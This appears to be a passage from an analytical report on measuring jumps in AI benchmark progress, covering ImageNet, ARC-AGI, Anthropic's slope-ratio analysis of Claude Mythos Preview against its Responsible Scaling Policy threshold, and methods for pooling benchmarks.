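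Following the same teams from year to year is less sensitive to who enters. XRCE improved by 7.8 points between 2010 and 2011, and the University of Tokyo's team improved by 8.6. The record improved by only 2.4 points, because NEC, which won in 2010, didn't return, and XRCE, which came second, had to close the gap to NEC's score before it could set a record. The contest had also shrunk from eleven entrants to four. For a normal distribution, the expected best of four draws is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.59 for eleven, so the winner should be worse with fewer entrants, other things being equal. NEC's absence and the smaller field both suggest that 2.4 points a year is too low and that a jump of 2.9 years is too high.

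The estimate of AlexNet's jump may also be too low, because the contest images changed between years and the 2012 set may have been harder. XRCE's error rose to 27.1% in 2012, although the team reported that its new training method was about 2% better than the previous year's on validation data. Each percentage point of error added by harder images would add about 0.4 years to the jump.

A measure that needs no dates gives a similar result. Gembris and colleagues mention a method by Solow and Smith, which divides a new record's margin over the old one by the old record's lead over the next-best earlier result. AlexNet beat the old record by 9.4 points, and the old record's lead was 2.4 points, so the ratio is 3.9. If scores did not tend to improve over time and became exponentially rarer towards the top, the gap between the best and second-best scores would be, on average, twice the gap between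 the second-best and third-best, and a new record would have a ratio of at least 3.9 about 34% of the time. The figure would be somewhat lower for a normal distribution.

The other entrants' scores and later contests suggest that AlexNet wasn't a fluke. The winner's lead over second place was 5.4 points in 2010, 5.2 in 2011 and 9.8 in 2012, and most of the field adopted AlexNet's kind of network within a year. The three winning scores alone aren't enough to rule out luck.

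### Two histories for o3

An analyst using ARC-AGI-1 has to decide which systems belong in the history. In each of the benchmark's puzzles, a system sees a few examples of a coloured grid and its transformed version, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a score of 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power.

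According to the same page, general language models took four years to go from 0% (GPT-3, 2020) to 5% (GPT-4o, 2024). Programs built specifically for the puzzles did much better over that time. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) gives the best contest scores as 20% in 2020, 33% in 2023 and 55.5% in 2024. A companion leaderboard allows internet access, so entrants can build on commercial models. Its best score two days before the o3 result was 53.6% (ARC Prize, *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024).

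| Earlier trend | 2020 | 2024 | Points a year | Jump size of o3 preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 0% | 5% | 1.25 | 56 years |
| Best purpose-built entries | 20% | 53.6% | 8.4 | 2.6 years |

o3 is a language model, which is a reason to compare it with earlier language models, as ARC Prize did when it called the result a "step-function increase". But OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training set, which makes it more like a contest entry than GPT-4o was. The comparison also skips OpenAI's o1, which came out between the two and scored much higher than GPT-4o. ARC Prize later put the ceiling for typical models that reason in a single chain of thought at around 30%. If 30% is the last earlier result for general models, o3's jump equals about six years of progress at the earlier rate.

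The 56-year figure is also very sensitive to error in the test scores. On 100 tasks, a score of 5% has a standard error of about 2 points. The jump would be 39 years if GPT-4o's true score was 7%, and 96 years if it was 3%. A rate this close to zero mostly shows that language models had barely begun to solve the puzzles, and nobody could have used it to predict when they would solve them.

The contest trend is the better guide to how early a machine solved three-quarters of these puzzles, though it combines scores from two different task sets. The 2020 score comes from a private set of 100 tasks, while the 53.6% and o3's 75.7% come from a semi-private set. Chollet and colleagues warn against comparing scores across the two. For example, with the same settings, o3 scored 82.8% on the public tasks and 75.7% on the semi-private ones, a difference that amounts to 0.8 years on the contest trend.

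The choice of test set can matter even more at the start of the trend. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the benchmark's results, starts its history with a score of 39.0% on the public tasks by a 2020 program called Icecuber. If the trend runs from there to 53.6%, it rises by only 3.7 points a year, and o3's jump grows to about six years of progress at that rate.

Participation may also have affected the contest scores. In 2024 the contest drew 1,430 teams and 17,789 entries, and Chollet and colleagues say that entrants had by then received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. If a program can solve 33% of such tasks, its score on a set of 100 has a standard error of up to 4.7 points. If 1,000 independent programs all had that ability, the best would score about 48%. The real effect was probably much smaller, because teams build on each other's work. If any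 part of the contest scores came from luck or from tuning to the private tasks, the true trend was slower and o3's jump was larger.

The jump disappears when submissions are combined. ARC Prize reports that a large ensemble of the contest's low-compute programs scored 81% on the private set, more than o3's 75.7%. In 2020, 49% of the tasks were solved by at least one team, so the field's combined score rose from 49% to 81% in four years, or 8 points a year. (The 49% is generous, because it assumes that someone could pick the right answer from all the teams' answers.) Compared with this trend, o3's score came about eight months late at its standard setting and less than a year early at its expensive one.

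The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview, with less computing power. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. A record-only series includes the preview, which was never released to the public, and omits the released model, because 53% was no longer a record. By early 2026, the survey's best score was 93.0%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the benchmark was nearly saturated. The contest trend would have reached that score in about 2029.

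### What people publish, and when

A series of all submissions is rarely complete. Teams have less reason to publish a system that falls short of the record, so a history compiled from papers overrepresents results near the record. This makes the typical result too high and the spread too narrow. Contests that post every entry have less of this bias, but entrants can still withdraw. The 2014 ImageNet tables, for example, omit four teams that submitted results but chose not to take part officially.

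Researchers also have a reason to stop improving a system once it sets a record. A short forum post, *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, gives the example of batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Later systems would do much worse without it, yet the paper that introduced it lowered the record ImageNet error only from 4.94% to 4.82%. According to the post, the researchers probably stopped improving their system once they had passed the record. Later teams made the remaining gains, so a big advance became a series of small steps.

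If this happens often, record-only series look smoother than the technology's actual progress, and analysts will overestimate how rare jumps are. The post was written quickly, by its own account, and rests mainly on one example. It names an exception, the ResNet design, which seems to have beaten the record by a wide margin because doing so was easy. A reply to the post agreed that such incentives add points to the curve but doubted that they prevent large jumps.

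Published scores can also be hard to compare. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* found that systems tested on at least 100 tasks averaged 38.8%, while those tested on fewer averaged 65.6%. Scores typically dropped by 10–20% from public to private tasks, but only 13 of 66 papers reported both. An analyst who pooled all of these results would mistake differences in testing for differences between systems. An all-submission series therefore needs rules about which results to include.

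Those rules can decide whether a result is a record. When ARC Prize ran the released o3 on its high setting, the model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. Counting only the answered tasks would make that score a record among runs within the cost limit, while marking the missing answers wrong would lower it to about 30%. ARC Prize left the run out because the tasks the model answered first tended to be easier.

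The timing of submissions affects both records-only series and series of all submissions. ImageNet held one contest a year, so a method ready a month after the deadline had to wait eleven months, and the date of a record could be off by most of a year. AI companies now release several models a month, so the dates are more precise, but a rate estimated from neighbouring records is less certain. If two scores each have a standard error of 1.5 points, the rate between them is uncertain by 2.1 points a year when they are a year apart, but by about 55 points a year when they are two weeks apart.

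A change in how often companies release models can look like a change in the rate of progress. Suppose a company's best internal system improves by 10 points a year. If the company releases it once a year, its best public system is on average half a year old and 5 points behind the internal one. With monthly releases, the average gap is only 0.4 points. Switching from yearly to monthly releases therefore adds 4.6 points to the public record beyond normal progress, which an analyst could mistake for almost half a year of extra progress.

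### Yearly bests, quantiles and flat stretches

Analysts can reduce these problems by taking the best result of each year, whether or not it is a record. This keeps the years in which the best result got worse and removes the slow rise that comes from accumulating attempts. If ten teams a year draw results from an unchanging distribution, the expected best so far rises from 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in the first year to 2.51 in the tenth, while the expected yearly best stays at 1.54. Gembris and colleagues argue that using each year's results gives more reliable estimates than using only the record-breaking ones. A yearly best still depends on how many teams submit that year, and it leaves a two-year-old benchmark with only two or three points.

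A high quantile, such as the score that 10% of submissions exceed, is steadier when turnout changes. For a normal distribution, it is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean whether there are 100 submissions or 10,000. But it needs a lot of submissions. With four teams in a contest, as in 2011, it is hardly different from the winner's score. It also moves when the mix of entrants changes, so an influx of beginners lowers it even if the best teams are improving. A jump calculated from a quantile shows how far the leading group moved, not how early one system arrived.

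A best-so-far curve uses only records but carries each one forward until someone beats it, so periods without a new record count toward the trend. This makes a large difference for AlphaGo. At the rate of 1.48 stones a year between MoGo's record and Zen's, the single-machine version was about seven months behind the trend. Carrying Zen's record forward to October 2015 cuts the earlier rate to 0.74 stones a year. The curve then runs up to AlphaGo's match, so there is no elapsed time to subtract, and the jump is about six years of progress at that rate.

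The carried-forward version is fairer here because DolBaram's game shows that people were still trying after 2012. Where nobody was trying, the flat stretch is a gap in the data, and carrying the record forward makes progress look slower than it was. Carrying a record forward day by day adds no information, but it turns a score that stands for a year into 365 identical data points. A standard regression would treat these as independent and give far too narrow an interval for the rate.

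Drawing a sloping line between neighbouring records, instead of a flat one, avoids the effect of release frequency. This is one of Epoch AI's four ways of preparing data. But the line uses the later record to fill in the period before it. Between Zen and AlphaGo, the line would rise by 1.2 stones a year and make the whole jump look like steady progress. To measure a jump, the analyst has to stop the sloping line at the last record before the jump.

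## A one-off jump or a faster trend

When a result lands ahead of the earlier trend, later results can follow several paths. In a level shift, progress returns to its old speed, so later results run parallel to the old line but above it. In a slope change, progress stays faster and the gap above the old line keeps growing. The early result may also have brought forward progress that was coming anyway, for example because a developer used several years' growth in computing power at once. In that case, scores stay flat until the old trend catches up.

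The invented benchmark's scores were 30, 34 and then 50. The 50 was 3 years ahead of a trend rising 4 points a year. The table continues the scores in each of these ways.

| Year | Old trend | Level shift | Slope change | Early arrival, then a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 42 | 54 | 66 | 50 |
| 5 | 46 | 58 | 82 | 50 |
| 6 | 50 | 62 | 98 | 50 |

Every path passes through 50 in year 3, so that score can't help an analyst choose between them, but the year 4 score can. A 66 in year 4 would be strong evidence of a slope change, since the standard error of a single score was 1.5 points. Telling a 54 from a 50 might take another year. A score from one month after the 50 would come too soon to help, because the expected score is 50.3 under a level shift and 51.3 under a slope change, and that difference is smaller than the error in one score.

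Analysts often summarise a suspected change of speed with the slope ratio, which is the slope after a breakpoint divided by the slope before it. If the later segment consists of just the last on-trend result and the new one, the ratio follows directly from the jump size:

**slope ratio = 1 + jump size / time since the last result**

In the example this is 1 + 3/1, or 4. The formula holds even if the jump is a pure level shift, with no change in the underlying speed. A five-month jump gives a ratio of 6 if the two results are one month apart, 3.5 if they are two months apart, and about 1.4 if they are a year apart. A high ratio over a short interval may therefore reflect the length of the interval more than the speed of progress.

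### Claude Mythos Preview at two breakpoints

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model's *System Card* (2026) introduced a slope-ratio test to check whether the company's progress was speeding up.

The test uses the AECI, Anthropic's variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI, made by Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model with a statistical method for scoring tests. The AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't comparable with the public ECI scores.

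Anthropic took the highest-scoring configuration of each of its models and dropped every model that did not beat all of its predecessors. It then fitted two straight lines to the remaining scores, with the slope changing at a breakpoint. It tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint, and the slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The table shows the breakpoints that gave the lowest and highest ratios.

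| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The earlier slopes are almost the same, so nearly all of the difference comes from the later segment. With a break at Opus 4.6, that segment contains only Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced 61 days after releasing Opus 4.6 on 5 February. The segment's slope is the gap between the two scores divided by a sixth of a year, so each point of error in that gap changes the slope by 6 points a year and the ratio by about 0.4.

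A slope of 67.4 implies a gain of about 11 points in 61 days, but the scores on Anthropic's chart look like roughly 153 and 161. A gain of 8 points gives 48 points a year and a ratio of about 3. A slightly different date, or a fitted line that passes a little below Opus 4.6, could explain the mismatch.

With the break at Opus 4.5, the later segment has three models over 134 days. That is still very little data, but the same errors distort the estimated slope less over a longer interval. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the steeper trend would continue.

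### The same score as a five-month jump

Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and conceded that it did not match Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic described the same Mythos Preview result differently, by fitting one straight line to its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line and Opus 4.7 about 1.0.

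Dividing 5.8 by 13.6 gives 0.43 years, so Mythos Preview's jump was about five months. Opus 4.7 was less than a month ahead, well within the scatter of earlier models.

A level shift of 5.8 points can create a steep later slope without any lasting change in speed. By the formula above, it produces a ratio of about 3.6 when the break is at Opus 4.6. For a break at Opus 4.5, suppose that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were exactly on the 13.6 line and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. A least-squares line through the three then rises 28.9 points a year, close to the 28.8 that Anthropic reported. The match is partly luck, because Anthropic's earlier slope in that fit was 15.5 rather than 13.6, but a single high score at the end of a short segment can account for the whole bend.

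Opus 4.7 falls on the old trend line, which weakly supports a one-off jump. The support is weak because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview only since 24 February, 51 days before Opus 4.7 came out, and any boost to their research may take longer than that to show up in a released model. Opus 4.7's score does suggest that something particular to Mythos Preview raised that model's score. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the card, attributes the excess to Mythos Preview's larger size, while Anthropic attributes it to specific advances by its human researchers. Either could raise scores once without changing the rate of progress.

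### Why the earlier rate changed between the cards

Within two weeks, Anthropic published two estimates of the earlier trend up to the same model, 15.7 and 13.6 points a year. The fitting method can't explain the difference. When the break is at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only model after it, so the later line can fit that score exactly, whatever the earlier line is. The earlier line therefore depends only on the models up to Opus 4.6, as the single line does. Either those models' scores changed between the two fits or the two series began at different models.

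Changed scores are a likely cause. Anthropic has since explained that it keeps updating the set of evaluations and refits the whole index each time, so the scores of old models shift from one card to the next. It considers the shifts well within its error bars, which is true for any single model. But a difference of about 2 points a year in the earlier rate is enough to move the ratio across a threshold of 2. Dividing the later slope of 28.8 by 15.5 gives 1.86, and dividing it by 13.6 gives 2.1.

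Anthropic's rule of including only record-setting models also raises the ratio. Opus 4.7 was left out because it scored below Mythos Preview. If Opus 4.6 was on the 13.6 line, adding Opus 4.7 to the segment from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview would lower the later slope from about 48 points a year to about 30, and the ratio from 3.6 to 2.2. The rule makes sense because Anthropic wants to know how fast its best system is improving, but it means the later segment always ends on a record, and weaker models that come afterwards can't lower the slope.

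### Error bars and stress tests

Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks. It used those it already happened to track, and a different reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the areas in which Mythos Preview is strongest. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for the new model. A test that a model almost always passes shows that its ability is high but not how high, so Mythos Preview's score depends heavily on the few harder tests.

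The error bars on the chart partly reflect this. Anthropic calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the middle 95% of the results. Any two of these subsets share most of their benchmarks, so their results tend to agree. For a plain average of benchmark scores, the spread between such subsets would be about half the usual standard error. The AECI is more complicated than an average, but its true uncertainty is probably wider than the bars. Resampling also can't show the effect of hard tests that nobody has written yet.

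Anthropic also ran ablations, in which it removed families of benchmarks and groups of models and recalculated the ratio, which it described as relatively stable. In a walk-forward analysis, it refitted the index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break from the trend when it first appears. If so, the apparent break at Mythos Preview would mean little.

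These checks address real weaknesses, and the second is unusually good practice for a company assessing its own model. The upward bend persisted through the checks, but Anthropic concluded in the same part of the card that the size of the bend "varies significantly" across the changes the company made to the data and method.

### Comparing with other developers

Anthropic's chart contains only its own models. If a company that is behind its rivals catches up, its own trend will bend upward even if the best result from any developer is in line with the earlier trend. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from May 2026, therefore compared Mythos Preview with publicly released models from all developers, and estimated the earlier trends from models that came out before it. The estimates depend heavily on the benchmark.

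| Measure | Estimated lead of Mythos Preview (months) |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic models only | 5 to 7 |
| Public ECI, rebuilt from published scores | about 1 (range −1 to 3.7) |
| Public ECI with some benchmarks swapped or added | about 2 (range 0.3 to 4.5) |
| Several cybersecurity tests, pooled | 0.75 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions), no web search | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | about 3 |
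| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 10 |

The ten-month figure, from SWE-bench Verified, is the least trustworthy. Top scores on that benchmark had barely moved for almost a year, so the earlier rate was close to zero. An OpenAI audit also found faults in at least 16.4% of the benchmark's problems, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed many of the faulty problems, and *How good is Mythos?* suggests that it had memorised some answers. Without SWE-bench Verified, the comparisons that include all developers give leads of a few weeks to about three months.

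Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of its cybersecurity skills. Surprisingly, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out within weeks of it, was about level with it on the comparable tests. On CyberGym, in which a system must reproduce known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. On one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, but Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 in its best attempt, so a pass-or-fail score would exaggerate the improvement.

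Release dates are another source of error. The blog post dated every other model by its general release, but used the announcement date for Mythos Preview, which had no general release. Other developers may also have had strong models in private testing for weeks before release. The first Mythos-class model that anyone could use was Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. Using that date for Mythos Preview would shrink its lead over Anthropic's own line from five months to three.

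*Opus 4.7 Part 1* argues for comparing Claude models only with one another, which makes sense for finding out whether Anthropic's own work has sped up. But finding out how early the world reached a given level of ability requires every developer's results, and by that measure Mythos Preview was probably one or two months early.

### The models that followed

Results from later models can distinguish a level shift from a slope change, and Anthropic published AECI results for three more such models by the end of July.

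Claude Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model scored it with 11 evaluations instead of the 25 used for previous launches. On this smaller set, Opus 4.7 scored 154.1, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 and Mythos Preview scored 158.3. The gain from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 was 1.4 points in 42 days, or about 12 points a year, close to the old rate of 13.6. Both scores are uncertain, so a difference this small is also compatible with many other rates. Opus 4.8 did not set a record, so the published slope ratios did not change.

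Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying weights as Fable 5, followed on 9 June and set a record. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, it scored modestly above Mythos Preview, and its jump above the historical line was similar in size. Anthropic concluded that its models were improving at a roughly constant rate.

Each reading of Mythos Preview implies a different distance between Mythos 5 and the old line. After a level shift, the distance would stay at about 5.8 points. If progress had continued at 28.8 points a year, the distance would have grown by 2.6 points in the 63 days between the two models. At 67.4 points a year, it would have grown by about 9. The distance for Mythos 5 was similar to that for Mythos Preview, which is hard to reconcile with growth of 9 points. Growth of 2.6 points could easily go undetected, since the 95% interval for Mythos 5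 extends about 4 points in each direction. Mythos 5 was therefore strong evidence against the ratio of 4.3 but not against the ratio of 1.86.

Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July and scored 162.1, compared with 161.3 for Mythos 5 on the same fit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls the two statistically indistinguishable and treats Opus 5 as a non-frontier model, even though its score was nominally the highest so far. If Anthropic had counted it as a record, the frontier's latest rise would have been 0.8 points in 45 days, or only 6.5 points a year.

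By 24 July, 108 days had passed since the Mythos Preview announcement. In that time, the old rate would have added 4 points to Mythos Preview's score, a rate of 28.8 points a year would have added 8.5, and a rate of 67.4 would have added 20. Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview range from 158.3 on the small set to about 161 on the original chart, so Opus 5 was 1 to 4 points higher. Scores from different fits don't match exactly, and the intervals are wide, but a gain of that size is what a level shift would produce. If anything, frontier progress since April has been slightly slower than the old rate.

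Among the Opus models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were on the old line, and Opus 5 was the first above it, at about the height of the Mythos models. An analyst who followed only the Opus series would have found no jump in April and a large one in July. Perhaps the advances behind Mythos Preview took a few months to reach the Opus models, or the July jump could be an early sign of faster progress. Anthropic doesn't interpret Opus 5 as a further change of slope, but it calls the evidence inconclusive.

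The evidence up to July favours a one-off rise of about five months' progress, after which Anthropic's frontier advanced at roughly its old speed. A lasting speed-up of a quarter or a half remains possible, because it would have added only 1 to 2 points to the score by July, less than the error in a single model's score. Epoch AI has found evidence of a longer-running acceleration across all developers, but it began well before Mythos Preview.

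### When a safety rule depends on the ratio

The distinction between a one-off jump and a faster trend matters to Anthropic because of how its Responsible Scaling Policy defines dangerous automation of AI research. As of version 3.1, the company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress increases dramatically, for example by doubling, for reasons related to the automation of research. Anthropic fears a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, and it wants the threshold to be met early in such a loop.

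In Anthropic's first analysis, the slope ratio was below 2 with one breakpoint and above 4 with another. A one-off jump can also push the ratio above 2 over a short interval without changing the pace for long. In the year up to the announcement, the old trend plus the 5.8-point jump comes to 19.4 points, or 1.4 years of progress at the old rate. Over the last 61 days, the ratio was 3.6. A rule about doubling the pace of progress needs to specify the period over which to measure it.

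Anthropic uses the overall trend to rule out danger, reasoning that if general progress has not accelerated, AI can't be accelerating it. But automation could speed up research while another source of progress, such as growth in computing power, slows down, and the two effects might cancel out. Also, with so few frontier models and such wide error bars, a real acceleration could easily go undetected.

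Because the trend did bend upward, Anthropic had to argue that AI was not the cause. It gave four reasons:

- **Human research.** The people behind the advances said in interviews that they had no significant help from the AI models of the time.
- **Timing.** The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects work done with earlier models, so it can't show what Mythos Preview itself contributes.
- **Productivity is not progress.** Technical staff estimated that the model made them about 4 times as productive, but research also needs computing power to test ideas. Anthropic calculated an overall speed-up of less than 2 times.
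- **Shrinking claims.** Early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions turned out, on checking, to describe smaller or different ones.

Anthropic calls the interviews its most direct evidence, but outsiders can't verify them because the details are commercially sensitive. Anthropic says external reviewers received more detail. The timing argument rules out Mythos Preview as the cause of the bend, but it doesn't establish whether the threshold had been crossed. If AI had caused the bend, earlier models would be responsible, and Anthropic had already judged those to be below the threshold.

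The productivity argument depends on how much a productivity gain speeds up overall progress, which researchers dispute. Anthropic estimates that doubling the speed of progress would take roughly a 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has estimated that speeding up the staff 4-fold would speed up progress about 1.75-fold. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, his estimate means that a gain of about 5.6-fold would be enough to double its speed, while Anthropic's means that a 4-fold gain speeds it up by only about 30%. The 4-fold figure is also uncertain, because it comes from an informal, opt-in poll of staff, and Anthropic has warned against relying on quick answers to such a question.

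For these reasons, Anthropic bases its decision mainly on its daily experience that the model can't replace its researchers, especially the senior ones. It concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, but with less confidence than for any previous model. It reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5 and Opus 5, where it described the test as whether AI had caused a "sustained" doubling.

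Requiring a sustained doubling avoids false alarms from level shifts, but makes the test slower. Suppose Anthropic's true rate doubled from 13.6 to 27.2 points a year. The company would need two models from after the change to distinguish this from a one-off jump. If each score has a margin of 4 points and the errors are independent, the difference between them has a margin of about 5.7. The extra 13.6 points a year would take five months to exceed that, and by then the company would have made as much progress as in ten months at the old rate.

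If Anthropic made two jumps the size of Mythos Preview's every year and progressed at its old pace in between, it would average 25.2 points a year, 1.85 times its old pace. Yet progress between jumps would show no acceleration, and each jump would look like a one-off when it happened.

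## Combining benchmarks to lengthen a short history

Anthropic had only eight frontier models to estimate its earlier rate from, and most single benchmarks offer fewer results than that. An analyst who can't wait for more results has to get the missing information from other benchmarks. One option is to measure how fast scores rise on similar benchmarks and rely on that rate when a benchmark has few results of its own. Another is to put many benchmarks on one scale, so that old ones cover the early years of a trend and new ones the recent years.

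### Borrowing a typical rate

The invented benchmark had scores of 30, 34 and then 50, so its earlier rate was 4 points a year and its jump size was 3 years. Suppose that similar benchmarks gain 8 points a year on average. The analyst could ignore them and use 4, or ignore the benchmark's own history and use 8. A random-effects model gives a compromise. It assumes that each benchmark has its own true rate and that all these rates come from one shared distribution, whose average and spread the analyst estimates from all the benchmarks together. The analyst then uses a weighted average of the benchmark's own rate and the typical one. The weight on the benchmark's own rate is

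**weight = spread² / (spread² + error²)**

where the spread is the standard deviation of the true rates across benchmarks, and the error is the standard error of this benchmark's own rate. With an error of 1.5 points in each score, the own rate of 4 has a standard error of 2.1. If the spread is 3 points a year, the weight is 9/(9 + 4.5), or two-thirds. The pooled rate is then 5.3 points a year, the 16-point gain equals 3 years of progress, and the jump size falls to 2 years.

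The result depends on how alike the benchmarks are.

| Spread of rates across benchmarks (points a year) | Weight on own rate | Pooled rate (points a year) | Jump size (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 7.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 67% | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 89% | 4.4 | 2.6 |

The pull is weaker when the history is longer. If the rate of 4 points a year came from scores three years apart, its standard error would be 0.7, and with a spread of 3 the jump size would be 2.8 years.

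Pooling also puts an upper limit on the jump size. The benchmark's own rate is 4 points a year with a margin of 4.2, a range that includes zero, so it sets no upper limit on the jump. The pooled rate is 5.3 with a margin of 3.4, which puts the jump size between 0.8 and 7.3 years if we ignore the error in the new gain. That range is still wide, but data from the other benchmarks make a rate near zero implausible.

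### Records on 435 benchmarks

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, tried this kind of pooling on real records. They began with speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, because its histories are much longer than those of AI benchmarks. They compared a pooled fit with one that used only a category's own history, using 25 game categories with at least 50 records each.

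Pooling helped most when the history was short. When the pooled fit had only the first three records in each category, its average error in forecasting later improvements was 3.29%. Fitting each category alone gave an error of 3.54%, barely better than the 3.55% from always forecasting no improvement. With 30 records, fitting each category alone did slightly better, at 1.25% against 1.27% for the pooled fit. Fitting each category alone had an advantage in these tests, because it could use every new record as it arrived, while the pooled fit could not.

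For AI, Erdil and Sevilla took results up to November 2021 from Papers with Code, a website that collected published benchmark scores. They found 1,552 improvements on earlier records across 435 benchmarks. No benchmark had more than 13 improvements, and the average was 3.6. They measured each improvement as a change in the log-odds of the error rate, and assumed that improvements shrink as records accumulate. They compared two forms of shrinking:

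- **Power law.** The size of the nth improvement is proportional to n raised to a fixed negative power.
- **Exponential decay.** Each improvement is smaller than the last by the same factor.

Erdil and Sevilla tested two models of how improvements shrink, one using exponential decay and the other a power law. In both, each benchmark had its own typical size of improvement, but improvements shrank at the same rate on all benchmarks. Letting that rate vary did not improve the forecasts. They took 254 benchmarks with at least three improvements, held back the last improvement on each, fitted the models to the rest, and then forecast the one held back. The average error was 10.8% for exponential decay and 10.6% for the power law, compared with 16.9% for always forecasting no improvement. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that their data could not establish which form was right.

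Short benchmark histories make it hard to tell a power law from an exponential curve. Under the fitted power law, the fourth improvement on a benchmark is typically 45% as large as the first. An exponential curve that matches the power law at the first and fourth improvements differs from it by no more than 14% at the second and third, while individual improvements typically miss either curve by a factor of about three. By the twelfth improvement the curves are further apart, at 24% of the first improvement for the power law and 5% for the exponential, but hardly any benchmark had that many improvements. In the long run, exponentially shrinking improvements would add up to a finite total, so the error rate would level off above zero, whereas under the fitted power law they would add up without limit, so the error rate would keep falling towards zero.

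In the same fit, the variance within a benchmark was 1.16, almost six times the variance between benchmarks, 0.20. The weighting formula above therefore gives a benchmark's history a weight of 15% if it contains one improvement. That history outweighs the typical benchmark only once it contains six improvements.

ImageNet's one improvement before AlexNet, in 2011, was 0.12 in log-odds, compared with 0.21 for a typical first improvement. Pulling ImageNet towards the typical benchmark gives a forecast of 0.13 for its second improvement, AlexNet. The actual improvement was 0.57, more than four times the forecast. Given the scatter in Erdil and Sevilla's fit, an improvement at least that large would happen about 10% of the time. That makes AlexNet's improvement unusual but not extraordinary, which fits their broader conclusion that sudden large improvements are rare but possible. About 2% of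 their forecasts were wrong by a factor of seven or more.

The pooled fit forecasts how large the next improvement will be but not when it will come, so it can't give a jump size in years. Erdil and Sevilla did model the dates of speedrunning records, but only for categories that already had at least 15.

Pooling also assumes that the other benchmarks are a fair guide to this one, and the available collections are probably biased. Erdil and Sevilla's fit left out benchmarks with fewer than three improvements, including those that stalled or were abandoned by researchers. An analyst who took a typical rate from the remaining benchmarks would expect too much progress and so underestimate the size of jumps. A new benchmark can also be unlike any of the old ones. FrontierMath Tier 4 rose by about 79 points a year, and pulling its estimated rate towards a figure from 2021 would have made ordinary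 progress look like a long series of jumps.

### Linking benchmarks through shared models

Pooling rates leaves each benchmark on its own scale. Item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams, puts them all on one. Applied to AI, it works like this:

1. Give each AI model one number for its ability, C.
2. Give each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
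3. Give each benchmark a slope, α, for how sharply scores rise as ability passes the difficulty.
4. Calculate the score that each model should get on each benchmark.
5. Adjust all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the calculated scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

The formula for the fourth step is the logistic curve:

**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

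The public ECI uses this formula. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. If a model's ability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. A large increase in raw score can therefore result from a benchmark's steep slope, without an unusual gain in ability.

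Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a practice version of a mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath. In log-odds, those scores are 1.27 and −1.45. If the two benchmarks had the same slope, FrontierMath would be 2.7 log-odds units harder. An older model that scored 50% on the contest and was never tested on FrontierMath would then be expected to score 6% on it.

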